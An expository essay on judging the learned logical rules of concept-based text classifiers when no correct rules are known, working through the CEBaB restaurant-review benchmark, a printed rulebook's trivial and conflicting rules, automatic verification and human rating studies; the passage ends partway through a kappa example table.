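# How to judge learned concept rules when no correct rules are known

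## Concept rules, and what is missing when no correct rules are known

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, whose outputs depend on millions of numerical weights that nobody can interpret. Researchers designed concept-based models to make part of this computation understandable. In these models, a neural network called the concept encoder first estimates which concepts from a short list are present in the text. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "service is bad". A task predictor then computes the class from the concepts. In some models the task predictor is a second neural network, and in others it is a logical rule learned from examples, such as "food bad and service not good, therefore negative".

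Concept rules are appealing because a person can read them, remove a condition that looks wrong, and check what the model will never do before anyone uses it. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of verifying that a model never outputs "apple" for something blue. But a short, readable rule can still be entirely accidental. When researchers have built a task themselves, they can compare the learned rules with the correct ones. If the class is the sum of two handwritten digits, for example, the correct rules are those of addition. Nobody has a list of correct rules for real text such as restaurant reviews, so researchers who work with it need another way to show that their rules mean anything. The methods they have found differ a good deal in what they can establish.

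### From a review to a label

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its collection of restaurant reviews with the sentence "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The sentence is labeled positive for food and ambience, negative for service, and unknown for noise, because it contains nothing about noise. Its overall rating is four stars out of five.

A concept encoder for such reviews has 12 outputs, because each of the four aspects can be good, bad or unknown. For the lobster sentence, an ideal encoder would mark four concepts as present (food good, ambience good, service bad, noise unknown) and the other eight as absent. Real encoders output probabilities, say 0.9 for "food good" and 0.1 for "ambience bad". A modeller can pass these scores on unchanged or round them at 50 per cent, so that each concept is either true or false. Debot and colleagues round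 them because, they argue, unrounded scores can encode far more than the concept itself, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose that "food good" tends to score 0.95 in enthusiastic reviews and 0.70 in grudging ones. A task predictor could then use the size of the score as a clue to the reviewer's general mood, and a rule that appears to be about food would partly depend on that mood.

The last step applies the rule. If the rule is "food good and ambience not bad, therefore positive", both conditions hold for the lobster sentence and the output is "positive", which agrees with the four stars. This step is easy to follow by hand. It is much harder to follow how the rule was produced, and the main designs differ in how they do this.

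### Two ways of learning a rule

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Deep Concept Reasoner, which generates a new rule for every input. For each concept, the encoder outputs a truth degree between 0 and 1 and an embedding, a list of numbers that may hold much more information about the input than the truth degree. Two small networks operate on the embedding. For a given class, one outputs the concept's sign, which determines whether the rule negates the concept, and the other outputs its relevance, which determines whether the concept appears in the rule at all. The model then evaluates the rule using only the truth degrees.

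Their worked example is a banana, with the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow". The truth degrees are 1, 0 and 1; the signs are 0, 0 and 1; the relevances are 0, 1 and 1. Softness drops out, roundness enters negated and yellowness enters plainly, which gives "not round and yellow, therefore banana", and that is true of the object. For values between 0 and 1 the model needs a version of "and" and "or" that works on degrees. Barbiero and colleagues use the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". With $c_i$ for the truth degree of concept $i$, $s_i$ for its sign and $r_i$ for its relevance, the output is

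$$\hat y=\min_i\,\max\{1-r_i,\ \ell_i\},\qquad \ell_i=\min\{\max(1-s_i,\,c_i),\ \max(1-c_i,\,s_i)\}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ measures how well the sign agrees with the truth degree. An irrelevant concept contributes 1, so it cannot lower the minimum. If the fruit were yellow only to degree 0.8, the output would fall from 1 to 0.8. The relevance scores compete, which keeps the rules short, and the user can adjust a setting to make them longer or shorter.

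A model of this kind has no fixed set of rules. To get an overview, one has to collect the rules it generated for the training examples and join them with "or", and Barbiero and colleagues concede that the result may not match the model's exact reasoning. Because the signs come from the input's own embedding, the networks can also tailor the rule to that input. In the classification errors that Barbiero and colleagues print, each rule restates whether each concept was detected. For example, where the first concept is absent and the other two are present, the rule is "not the first, and the second, and the third". Such a rule is bound to be true of its input, but that doesn't show that it has anything to do with the class.

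Yang (2025), in *CLMN*, extended the scheme to restaurant reviews, after using ChatGPT to suggest and label additional concepts such as cleanliness and menu variety. In the printed formula, the rule combines only the sign and relevance scores, so a concept's truth degree affects the rule only through the embedding used to compute those scores. The model's final answer comes from a direct route that uses the text together with the concepts, and the rules serve only as an explanation. With BERT as the base model, the direct route reached 69.26 per cent accuracy and the rules 65.35 per cent, from which Yang infers that the concepts cannot fully explain some of the labels.

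The Concept-based Memory Reasoner of Debot and colleagues takes the opposite course and learns a limited set of rules for each class, the rulebook, which anyone can print out after training. Each rule assigns every concept one of three roles. A positive concept must be present, a negative concept must be absent, and an irrelevant concept does not matter. "Food bad and service not good" is thus a rule in which "food bad" is positive, "service good" is negative and the other ten concepts are irrelevant. A separate network, the rule selector, takes the text (in the form of an embedding) and distributes a total weight of 1 over the rules. The probability of the class is

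$$p(y=1\mid x)=\sum_{s}p(s\mid x)\prod_{i}q_{s,i},$$

where $p(s\mid x)$ is the selector's weight for rule $s$ on the text $x$. The factor $q_{s,i}$ is 1 if concept $i$ is irrelevant in that rule, the probability of the concept if its role is positive, and one minus that probability if its role is negative.

An invented rulebook for the class "positive" has two rules: (A) food good and ambience not bad; (B) service good and food not bad. In this example, the encoder outputs 0.9 for "food good", 0.05 for "food bad", 0.1 for "ambience bad" and 0.1 for "service good" for the lobster sentence, and the selector gives weight 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. Rule A scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and rule B scores 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The model's output is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.095, or about 0.60, so it classifies the review as positive. Debot and colleagues round the concepts first in their experiments. Rounding them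 here makes A true and B false, so the output is 0.7. With rounded concepts, the output is the total weight the selector gives to true rules.

This gives the selector so much power that, as Debot and colleagues prove, it can produce any classification with only three rules: one that has no conditions and is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. To output "yes", the selector chooses the first rule. To output "no", it chooses the second, or the third if every concept is present. The concepts then play no part in the classification. Debot and colleagues conclude that the selector in this case merely stands in for the class, and that the interpretability of the whole model depends on what the learned rules look like. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the rules are good. On restaurant reviews, their model classified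 85.1 per cent correctly, against 88.7 per cent for a network without concepts, but a rulebook of empty formulas could in principle have done as well as their model.

The selector also receives a rich input. For the review data, Debot and colleagues first trained BERT to predict the 12 concepts and the review's label together, then used its internal representation of each text as the input to their model. That representation was therefore already optimised for the overall sentiment before the model learned any rules.

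To discourage empty rules, Debot and colleagues add a term to the training objective. When the selector picks a rule for a text that belongs to the class, the term rewards the rule for resembling the concepts of that text. A concept whose role in the rule matches the text scores 1, an irrelevant concept scores 0.5, and a mismatch scores 0. The idea comes from prototype theory in psychology, which holds that people grasp a category through its typical members. The term can also add conditions that do not improve accuracy. For example, if none of the texts for which the selector picks a certain rule mention noise, the rule is equally accurate with the condition "noise unknown" or with no condition on noise, but the added term favours including the condition. A condition may therefore describe what is typical of a group of texts without having any bearing on why they are positive or negative.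 The term does not apply to texts outside the class, so the rules selected for them need not resemble them.

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) presents a successor model that extends the use of rules to the concepts themselves. The encoder predicts only a few concepts from the input, and selected rules derive the rest from those. Doubts about what a rule means therefore also apply to the concepts derived with it.

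### A benchmark without true rules

The reviews in these examples come from CEBaB, the Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark. Abraham and colleagues made it to measure how much a change in one aspect of a meal changes a classifier's output, not for rule learning. This required pairs of reviews that differ in only one aspect, so they took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them, for instance by making the food bad and keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five crowdworkers labelled each aspect as positive, negative or impossible to tell, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. A label counts if at least three of the five chose it. For a two-class version, Abraham and colleagues treat one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, and leave out texts with three.

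Debot and colleagues turn the aspect labels into the 12 concepts described above and define two tasks, "positive" and "negative", each with its own rulebook of at most 15 rules. They can report that the rules for digits exactly match the known answer. For the review rules, they write that "a qualitative inspection shows that they are still meaningful".

Nobody can write down the correct rules and compare the learned ones with them, mainly because no rule produced the star ratings. Crowdworkers read a text and rated it, and they were free to respond to anything in it. A few of the texts that Abraham and colleagues print, some original and some rewritten, show how loosely the ratings are connected to the concepts.

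| Text | Aspect | Five labels for the aspect | Five star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food was average, but the service was terrible." | food | negative, negative, negative, unknown, positive | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| "The food was above average, but the service was terrible." | food | positive (all five) | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" | ambience | negative, negative, negative, unknown, unknown | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
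| "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" | ambience | unknown, unknown, unknown, negative, positive | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 |

In the first row, the majority labelled "average" as negative, while one person labelled it positive. A rule about bad food depends on that decision. The last row shows a more serious problem. The sentence contains nothing about food, service or noise, and the majority found nothing about ambience either, so every aspect appears to be unknown. Yet the rating is five stars, because the guest loved the afternoon. Another text, "this is a HOTEL restaurant", contains equally little about the four aspects, and its rating is three stars. A rule that uses only the 12 concepts must give both texts the same rating, so no rule over these concepts could be exact for texts like these.

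The benchmark does give reliable averages. Abraham and colleagues calculate from their pairs of texts that a change from bad to good food raises the rating by an average of 1.84 stars. The figure is 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambience and 0.72 for noise. These averages can count against a rule that ranks the aspects absurdly, but many different rulebooks are compatible with them.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) gives the benchmark a known correct rule by replacing the label with one that the rule defines. The new label is decided by a vote among five concepts, which are the four aspects and the star rating converted into the same vocabulary. A tie for first place between positive and negative counts as "conflict". But the vote is a poor guide to what reviewers think. "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" has one positive vote, from its stars, and apparently four votes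 for "unknown", so its new label would be "unknown". Researchers can use this version to test whether a program recovers the voting rule, but not whether the rules a model found for the original ratings are any good.

### Five questions in one word

Researchers can mean quite different things when they call a rule "meaningful". Debot and colleagues mean that the rules for reviews look sensible when read. Barbiero and colleagues use the word for rules that match a known answer. On a dataset of molecules with no known answer, they also use it for rules that contain chemical groups already known to be harmful. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

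Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish comprehensibility, justifiability and plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it violates fewer of the constraints that follow from the user's prior knowledge. It is more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it as satisfactory or right. Comprehensibility is therefore assessed by counting errors, justifiability by comparing the model with prior knowledge, and plausibility by asking people.

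Examples from Fürnkranz and colleagues show that a rule can have some of the three properties and lack others. A model by which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible, since anyone with a calendar can apply it, but it agrees with nothing we know about weather. To illustrate plausibility, or how convincing people find a rule, they compare two rules about the quality of life in cities. Users gave good ratings to "Many events take place" as a condition for high quality of life, but low ratings to a rule that requires at least one record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules are easy to apply, and Fürnkranz and colleagues consider both consistent with prior knowledge, since a lively music industry may well go together with a pleasant city.

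Fürnkranz and colleagues treat the three as successive steps, because one must understand a model before comparing it with one's knowledge, and a model that contradicts that knowledge will not be plausible. This seems right for a careful expert. It is less certain for a hurried reader, who may accept a rule because its words sound familiar, without working out what it implies. The definitions can also only rank rulebooks against each other. They include no threshold above which a rulebook counts as meaningful, which is one reason a claim about a single rulebook is so hard to assess when there is no other to compare it with.

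None of the three definitions refers to what the model computes. Faithfulness does, because it is the degree to which an explanation is true to the system it explains. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, call it fidelity and make it one of three aspects in their scheme, alongside generalizability and persuasibility. Generalizability is how well the knowledge in an explanation holds up on new data. For a set of rules, you can measure this by applying the rules to test examples. Persuasibility is how useful an explanation is to people, and it covers both comprehension and satisfaction, which Fürnkranz and colleagues keep separate. The scheme has no separate aspect for agreement with prior knowledge.

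Yang, Du and Hu argue that explanations lack a ground truth because people want different kinds. An engineer examining a self-driving car may want a detailed explanation and its driver a brief one, so there is no single correct explanation to compare with. They also warn that explanations made to please people may persuade them without interpreting the system. CEBaB has a different gap, because nobody knows how its crowdworkers decide on star ratings. Even if someone found out, the result would be the correct rule for the reviews, and a model might still compute its answers in another way.

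Rule-based models are usually assumed to be faithful. Yang and colleagues credit models that explain themselves, such as sets of decision rules, with full fidelity because the rules are the model. That is fair for a classical rule learner, but for the models above it covers at most the last step. The Memory Reasoner evaluates its selected rule exactly as written, but one neural network predicts which concepts are true and another selects the rule. Its rulebook lists every rule that can be applied but doesn't show when each one is used. In the Deep Concept Reasoner, a network composes the rule itself, and in CLMN the final answer does not come from the rule.

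A rule can be easy to understand and still be incorrect. For example, the invented rule "noise unknown and food not bad, therefore positive" is highly comprehensible, because anyone can apply it after a minute's instruction. But the review "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" doesn't complain about food or mention noise, so a person who applies the rule without mistakes will call it positive, even though all five raters gave it one star.

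The rule's plausibility is doubtful. Most people would accept decent food as a reason for a good review, but would wonder why it matters that the review doesn't mention noise. Whether the rule is justifiable depends on how many of the model's rules one considers. Abraham and colleagues found that changing noise from good to unknown lowers the rating by 0.47 stars on average, so a model that requires unknown noise and has no corresponding rule for good noise conflicts with that finding. If a second rule covers reviews with good noise, the objection disappears. Fürnkranz and colleagues define justifiability for whole models, and a judgment about one rule may change once the others are considered.

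One cannot tell whether the rule is faithful by reading it. Suppose it is in the rulebook of a Memory Reasoner. If the selector gives it full weight on every text, the rule describes exactly how the model gets from concepts to label. But the selector might give it weight only on texts whose embedding already marks them as favourable, and otherwise switch to a rule that is always false. The printed rule would be the same in both cases, and the model would evaluate it just as exactly, but in the second case the selector would have separated good reviews from bad ones before the rule was applied.

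The rule may rarely apply outside the dataset. About six in ten of the CEBaB texts with noise labels have "unknown" as the majority label, so the first condition, "noise unknown", usually holds and restricts the rule little. On a review site whose form asks every guest about the noise level, that condition would hardly ever be true, so the rule would almost never apply, however well it works on OpenTable reviews.

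## Reading the learned rules

The most direct way to judge a rulebook is to read it, and Debot and colleagues base their claim about the restaurant reviews on reading the rules. In the main text, they support it with two: "food not good, ambience not good and noise not good, therefore negative" and "food not bad, ambience not bad and noise unknown, therefore positive". Both look sensible at first sight, although it isn't obvious why a positive review should leave out the noise.

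Evidence of this kind is common. Yang illustrates the rules of CLMN with a single sentence, about a restaurant with good food, a lot of noise and portions too small for the price. In *RulePrompt*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) learn rules about words instead of concepts (for example, "penalty" together with "goal" would indicate sport) and list "intuitive logical rules" among their results. A few selected examples show that a model can produce a readable rule, but not what its other rules look like or which ones it uses. Debot and colleagues also print a complete rulebook for the reviews in an appendix, so readers can check whether the two examples are typical.

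### The complete rulebook

The rulebook contains 12 rules from one training run. Rule 9 is the positive example from the main text. The negative example is not in the rulebook, so it probably comes from another run. The table shortens the rules by omitting conditions that are already implied by others. Each aspect is either good, bad or unknown, so "noise unknown" implies "noise not good" and "noise not bad".

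| Rule | Class | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | none |
| 2 | negative | food bad, ambience not bad, service not good, noise unknown |
| 3 | negative | food not bad, ambience not bad, service not good, noise unknown |
| 4 | negative | food bad, ambience not good, service not good, noise unknown |
| 5, 6, 7 | negative | food good, bad and unknown at once, and others |
| 8 | positive | none |
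| 9 | positive | food not bad, ambience not bad, noise unknown |
| 10 | positive | food bad, service not good, noise unknown |
| 11 | positive | food bad, ambience not bad, noise unknown |
| 12 | positive | food good, bad and unknown at once, and others |

Half of these rules cannot distinguish one review from another. Rules 1 and 8 have no conditions, so they are true of every text. Rules 5, 6, 7 and 12 can never be true, because they require the food to be good, bad and unknown at once.

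The other six rules have real conditions, and all six require that the review not mention noise. If a guest complains about loud music, all six are false, and the model can call the review positive only if the rule selector picks rule 8. Many CEBaB texts mention noise, so this situation is not rare.

Of the six, rule 4 is what most people would expect, and rule 9 is reasonable apart from the noise. Rule 3 is strange because it leads to "negative" without requiring anything bad in the review. Rules 10 and 11 lead to "positive" but require bad food.

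### Two reviews that fit both classes

Every review that satisfies rule 3 for "negative" also satisfies rule 9 for "positive". Rule 9 requires that the food is not bad, the ambience is not bad and the noise is unknown. Rule 3 has the same conditions and also requires that the service is not good. For example, in the invented review "The pasta was wonderful," an ideal concept encoder marks the food as good and the other three aspects as unknown. An unknown aspect counts as neither good nor bad, so the review satisfies both rules. The lobster sentence with the rude waiter, which has four stars, also satisfies both.

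The second case is a text from CEBaB, "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Most crowdworkers labelled the food as negative, and most gave the text two stars. With bad food, bad service and nothing about ambience or noise, it satisfies rule 2 for "negative". But rule 10, which is for "positive", is the same as rule 2 without the condition on ambience, so every review that satisfies rule 2 also satisfies rule 10.

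Rule 4 is also rule 10 with one added condition, "ambience not good". An ambience labelled good satisfies the ambience condition in rule 2, one labelled bad satisfies the one in rule 4, and one labelled unknown satisfies both. Rules 2 and 4 together therefore cover exactly the reviews that rule 10 covers, so the rulebook covers the same group of reviews twice, once as negative and once as positive.

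Four aspects with three possible labels each give 81 combinations, few enough to check one by one. Fourteen satisfy at least one of the rules for "negative" (2, 3 and 4), and all fourteen also satisfy at least one of the rules for "positive" (9, 10 and 11). Six others satisfy only rules for "positive", and all six include good service. The remaining 61 satisfy none of the six rules. Some combinations are more common than others in real reviews, but the rules with conditions don't point to "negative" alone for any of them.

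The model still has to answer, so a selector chooses a rule separately for each class. For the review about the terrible service, the model should answer yes to "negative" and no to "positive". It gets the first answer right if the selector picks rule 1, 2 or 4, which are true of this review, and the second if the selector picks rule 9 or 12, which are false. If the selector picked rule 10 instead, the model would label the review positive, and the explanation would be that the food was bad and the service was not good.

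The 12 rules don't favour any of these choices over another. The selector chooses using BERT's representation of the text, and Debot and colleagues had already trained BERT to predict the overall sentiment. In their formula for the whole model, each rule includes the condition that the selector has picked it. The printed rules omit this condition, which decides the outcome for these two reviews.

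### How much the selector can do alone

The proof that three trivial rules are enough for any yes-or-no classification also works for unrounded concept scores. For a yes, the selector can choose the rule without conditions, which still outputs 1. For a no, it must choose a rule whose output is at most 0.5, and one of the other two rules always qualifies. Let $p_i$ be the probability of concept $i$. The rule that requires every concept outputs $\prod_i p_i$, which is below 0.5 if any $p_i$ is, because no factor is greater than 1. The rule that requires every concept to be absent outputs $\prod_i (1-p_i)$, which is at most 0.5 if every $p_i$ is at least 0.5, because every factor is then at most 0.5.

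*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* reduces the number of rules to two in a proof for the successor model. Applied to reviews, the two rules could be "food good, therefore positive" and "food not good, therefore positive". For any review, exactly one of them is true, so the selector can produce either answer by choosing between them. Both look like ordinary rules, which makes them harder to recognise as empty than a rule without conditions. If a researcher printed only the first as an example, the model would look sensible.

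The selector could sort all reviews into positive and not positive using only two rules from the review rulebook, rule 8, which is always true, and rule 12, which is always false. It could do the same for "negative" with rules 1 and 5. The proof shows only that this is possible. Other experiments by Debot and colleagues give some idea of how much it happens.

One experiment uses CelebA, more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes. The model had to predict whether a person is male, has black hair and has wavy hair. Debot and colleagues gradually reduced the number of concepts to one, "5 o'clock shadow". Their model's accuracy remained high, while the accuracy of models that predict from the concepts alone fell sharply. With one concept, the rulebook for each class contained a rule without conditions, one that requires a shadow and one that requires its absence.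 Beard shadow doesn't indicate whether someone's hair is wavy, so the selector must have obtained the answer from the image. Debot and colleagues write that these rules "cannot be considered meaningful". The extreme case in the proof can therefore occur in a trained model.

A test on the restaurant reviews isolates the selector's contribution. Debot and colleagues used one of the two classes and six of the 12 concepts, and trained a decision tree on the predicted concepts. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path that ends in "yes" amounts to a rule. They copied these rules into their model and prevented it from learning any others. The model was still more accurate than the tree, and Debot and colleagues attribute the difference to the selector. This seems right because, although the two systems had separately trained concept encoders, the encoders of both designs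 were almost equally accurate in the main experiments, at 92.8 and 92.7 per cent.

With the tree's rules alone, the selector could improve on the tree only by rejecting reviews that the tree had accepted. If a review satisfies none of the rules, the answer is no whichever rule the selector picks. If it satisfies one of them, the tree answers yes, but the selector can change the answer to no by picking a different rule that the review doesn't satisfy. When Debot and colleagues also let the model learn up to 15 rules of its own, accuracy rose further. A rule without conditions would have been enough to let the selector change answers from no to yes as well, but they don't print the rules that the model added.

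The main results suggest that the selector's access to the text adds only one or two percentage points of accuracy when all 12 concepts are available. The Memory Reasoner classified 85.1 per cent of the reviews correctly. A decision tree that sees only the rounded concepts reached 83.2 per cent, a neural network 83.7 per cent and XGBoost, a method that combines many trees, 83.8 per cent. The neural network and XGBoost are very flexible, so they probably extract most of the information in the predicted concepts, and the Memory Reasoner's lead over them probably comes from the text.

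This result means that the concepts are enough to classify most reviews correctly, and that good rules for them exist. Using a single decision tree, in which each review follows only one path, lowers accuracy by only two points. But the Memory Reasoner may not use the concepts for those reviews, because its selector could have obtained the same answers from the text.

### The case for the odd rules

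Debot and colleagues explain that the rule without conditions is there because the other rules cannot produce a yes for every negative review in the training data. They regard the rules with real conditions as prototypes, or descriptions of typical cases. They take rule 2 to mean that some reviews with bad food and without good service are negative even though the ambience might not be bad. They take rule 3 to mean that a review "can be negative" if the service is not good, even when nothing else is bad. On this view, rule 3 covers a group of exceptions. It means that some reviews of this kind are negative, so similar positive reviews do not count against it.

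The training objective supports this reading. One term rewards a rule for resembling its texts, which favours conditions that all of them meet, while accuracy favours ignoring concepts that only some of them have. The ideal result is a rule that lists exactly what its texts have in common. If training succeeded, the negative reviews for which the selector picks rule 3 have no bad food, no bad ambience, no good service and no mention of noise.

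Rules can also conflict because concepts are missing. In one experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for 0 and 1. The model then learned the same rule for a sum of 3 and for a sum of 4, namely that there is a 3 and no other known digit. No rule over the remaining concepts could do better, because they cannot distinguish 3 + 0 from 3 + 1. The selector therefore has to use the image. Star ratings also depend on more than four aspects, so the conflicting rules for reviews may have the same cause.

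This may well be how such rules arise, but it limits what a reader can learn from them. It is clear what the selector has to detect in an image of a digit, but not what it detects in a review. Describing a group also doesn't give a reason for its classification. If rule 10 is a prototype, there should be a group of positive reviews that report bad food and don't report good service. Debot and colleagues do not comment on rules 10 and 11, and without counts, we can't tell whether this group is large or consists of a few texts with doubtful labels.

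The prototype reading applies only when the answer is "yes". Any false rule can produce a "no". If the selector picks rule 5 for a favourable review, the explanation is that the review isn't negative because the food wasn't good, bad and unknown all at the same time. Debot and colleagues list the lack of explanations for "no" answers as a limitation.

Their method of choosing settings also weakens inspection as evidence. They chose most settings by accuracy alone, but three were "also chosen based on the learned rules": the size of the rulebook, the size of the model's internal representation of a rule, and the weight of accuracy relative to the prototype term, which they chose from a list of six values. This is a sensible way to develop a model, but if researchers compare several rulebooks, keep one they like and then find its rules meaningful, the finding partly results from their own choice.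 Debot and colleagues don't specify what they were looking for or what the rejected rulebooks contained.

To their credit, they disclose this and print the review rulebook in full in the appendix, without which nobody could have found the conflicts. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* prints only selected rules for the successor model, each with a short "intuition". One rule about birds is "throat not yellow, therefore throat black", and the intuition is that the two colours exclude each other. But this only means that a yellow throat isn't black. A throat that isn't yellow could also be white. For the rule "a port and a tire, therefore a dock", the intuition is that ports have docks, which doesn't explain the tire. Readers can easily miss such gaps when a plausible comment accompanies the rule.

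### Comparison with outside knowledge

Inspection is more convincing if the reader compares the rules with existing knowledge. Barbiero and colleagues did this with Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, each labelled as mutagenic (able to change DNA) or not. The dataset has no concept labels, so they trained a neural network on the molecules, sorted its internal representations of atoms into 30 clusters and used each cluster as a concept. To find out what a cluster stands for, a person has to look at drawings of five examples and identify what they have in common. Barbiero and colleagues then looked for chemical groups with known harmful effects in the rules for mutagenic molecules. They report that many of the rules include phenols and dimethylamines, which can be highly toxic in combination.

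They call this an indirect check, and it has an advantage over a general impression that the rules are meaningful, because the list of harmful groups doesn't depend on the model. But the rules are so long that they could easily match the list by chance. On average, a rule contains 13.57 of the 30 concepts, including negated ones. In random rules of this length, any given concept would appear in about 45 per cent of the rules, and any given pair of concepts in about 20 per cent. The decision trees that Barbiero and colleagues trained on the same concepts averaged 4.84 conditions per rule, and at that length a given concept would appear in only 16 per cent of random rules. It is therefore not enough to report that "many" rules contain the harmful groups. One would need to know how many do, whether they require the group to be present or absent, and how often the same groups appear in rules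 for harmless molecules. Toxicity and mutagenicity are also different properties, so a match with a list of toxic groups is only loosely relevant to the label.

For the restaurant reviews, the closest thing to such outside knowledge is the averages that Abraham and colleagues calculated from their edited texts, in which food matters most. Rules 10 and 11 fit these averages poorly because they require bad food for a positive review and don't require anything else to be good. Rules 3 and 9 fit better. They differ only in the condition "service not good", which is in the negative rule, as expected. Rule 2 is also implausible, because it adds to rule 10 the condition that the ambience is not bad, and this changes the review from positive to negative.

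### Automatic checks

A computer can check some properties of a rulebook more reliably than a reader can. Debot and colleagues convert the rulebook into a logical formula in which a variable $s_j$ is true if the selector picks rule $j$, and exactly one of these variables is true. In their example, the first rule requires concept 1, and the second requires concept 1 and the absence of concept 2. The formula is

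$$(s_1\oplus s_2)\wedge\bigl(y\Leftrightarrow(s_1\wedge c_1)\vee(s_2\wedge c_1\wedge\neg c_2)\bigr),$$

where $\oplus$ means that one of the two is true but not both. Whichever rule the selector picks, $y$ can be true only if $c_1$ is. A program can establish this by trying all combinations of values, and the result then holds for every future input. This is how the user of a concept-based model could find out what it will never do.

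For the digits, Debot and colleagues verified that no rule requires two different digits in the same image. For CelebA with 12 concepts, they verified that the model never predicts wavy hair for a bald person. Two of the three rules for wavy hair contain the condition "not bald". The third requires all 12 concepts at once, including "bald" and "blond hair", and they treat it as always false because nobody is both. However, the concept encoder predicts each attribute separately, and nothing in the model prevents it from marking a face as both bald and blond. The guarantee therefore holds only if the encoder makes no contradictory predictions, and only for people it recognises as bald.

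The review rulebook places no restriction on the model's answers. Suppose a user wants to be certain that the model never calls a review positive if both food and service are bad. This check fails because the selector can always pick rule 8, which is true of any review. It can also always pick rule 12, which is false of any review, so either answer is possible for every combination of concepts. The user could delete rule 8, but then the model could never call a review positive if it mentions noise.

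Automatic checks can still reveal defects in such a rulebook. A program can find every rule that is always true or never true, and every pair of rules for opposite classes that a single review can satisfy. These checks were enough to find the conflicts described above. But a program cannot decide which properties a good rulebook should have, so someone has to write them down first.

### A better way to inspect a rulebook

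Researchers should first print every rule, along with how often the selector picks it. For digit addition, Barbiero and colleagues listed every rule that their model generated for 10,000 training examples, together with its frequency. Each correct rule occurred between 72 and 137 times. The only incorrect rule, 3 + 6 = 8, occurred once, so it hardly matters. A similar count for the reviews would show whether the model uses rule 10 often or rarely, and how many positive answers come from rule 8 and therefore have nothing to do with the concepts.

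Each rule needs two accuracy figures, because the selector can make a poor rule look good. The first covers all cases that satisfy the rule's conditions, and the second covers only those for which the selector also picks the rule. Debot and colleagues report neither figure, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 400 reviews in a test set satisfy rule 3 and that 100 of them are negative. The conditions alone are then correct in 25 per cent of cases. If the selector picks the rule for 90 of the 400 reviews and 81 of these are negative, the second figure is 90 per cent. If researchers reported only this figure, rule 3 would seem excellent, although most of its apparent accuracy would come from information the selector takes from the text. The second figure should count only cases in which the selected rule is true, because the selector can produce the answer no by picking a false rule.

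The next step is to mark the trivial rules and the conflicting pairs, which a program can do. A conflict isn't necessarily an error, as the digits without 0 and 1 show. But researchers who keep conflicting rules should report how many texts satisfy both and how often the selector chooses correctly between them.

Finally, researchers should decide what counts as a meaningful rulebook before they train the model. If they use the learned rules to choose its settings, they should then judge a rulebook from a fresh run. For reviews, they might specify that any rule for "positive" that requires bad food must also require something else to be good, and that at most one positive answer in twenty may come from a rule without conditions. Rules 10 and 11 of the printed rulebook violate the first criterion, but that criterion is easy to think of after reading them, so it would be a fair test only for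 the next rulebook.

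## Asking people whether a rule makes sense

Researchers who read their own rulebook know which rules they hoped to find, so asking other people whether the rules make sense gives a more independent opinion. This measures how plausible the rules seem, and the result depends heavily on who the raters are and what they see.

### How a rating study works

Authors understand the task but have a stake in the result. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, have no such stake, but they may know little about the subject, and they earn more if they work fast. How much knowledge they need depends on the topic. Anyone who eats out can judge a rule about restaurants, but only a chemist can judge one about mutagenic molecules.

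Raters can see the rule alone, the rule with examples, or the rule with a text and the model's label for it. Rule 10 of the review rulebook is "food bad, service not good and noise unknown, therefore positive". Most people who see only the rule will probably reject it. If they also see three positive reviews that satisfy it, they may decide it describes a real group of forgiving guests. If they see it as the explanation of a single correct label, they may approve the rule because they approve of the label. Researchers can also hide the label and ask people to predict it, but this tests whether people can use the rule, not what they think of it.

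People can accept or reject a rule, score it from 1 to 5, or say which of two rules they prefer. A score of 4 is hard to interpret if nobody knows what score the same people would give a bad rule. Asking for a preference avoids this problem and fits Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition of plausibility, which only ranks models against each other.

Raters should also be blind to which method produced each rule. Blinding helps little if all the rules come from one model, because the raters can guess that the researchers hope for approval. It helps to mix in some weak rules, such as learned rules with the class reversed. If raters accept those too, their approval of the other rules is only weak evidence that those rules make sense.

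Finally, several people should rate each rule, so that researchers can check whether they agree. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when raters accept nearly everything, since they would then agree most of the time even if they decided at random. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of raters who give the same verdict, averaged over the rules, and $P_e$ is the share expected if raters gave verdicts at random with the same overall acceptance rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for worse-than-chance agreement. In this invented example, three people rate ten rules.

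| Number of rules | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | accept | accept | accept | 1 |
| 1 | accept | accept | reject | 1/3 |
| 1 | reject | accept | accept | 1/3 |
| 1 | reject | reject | reject | 1 |

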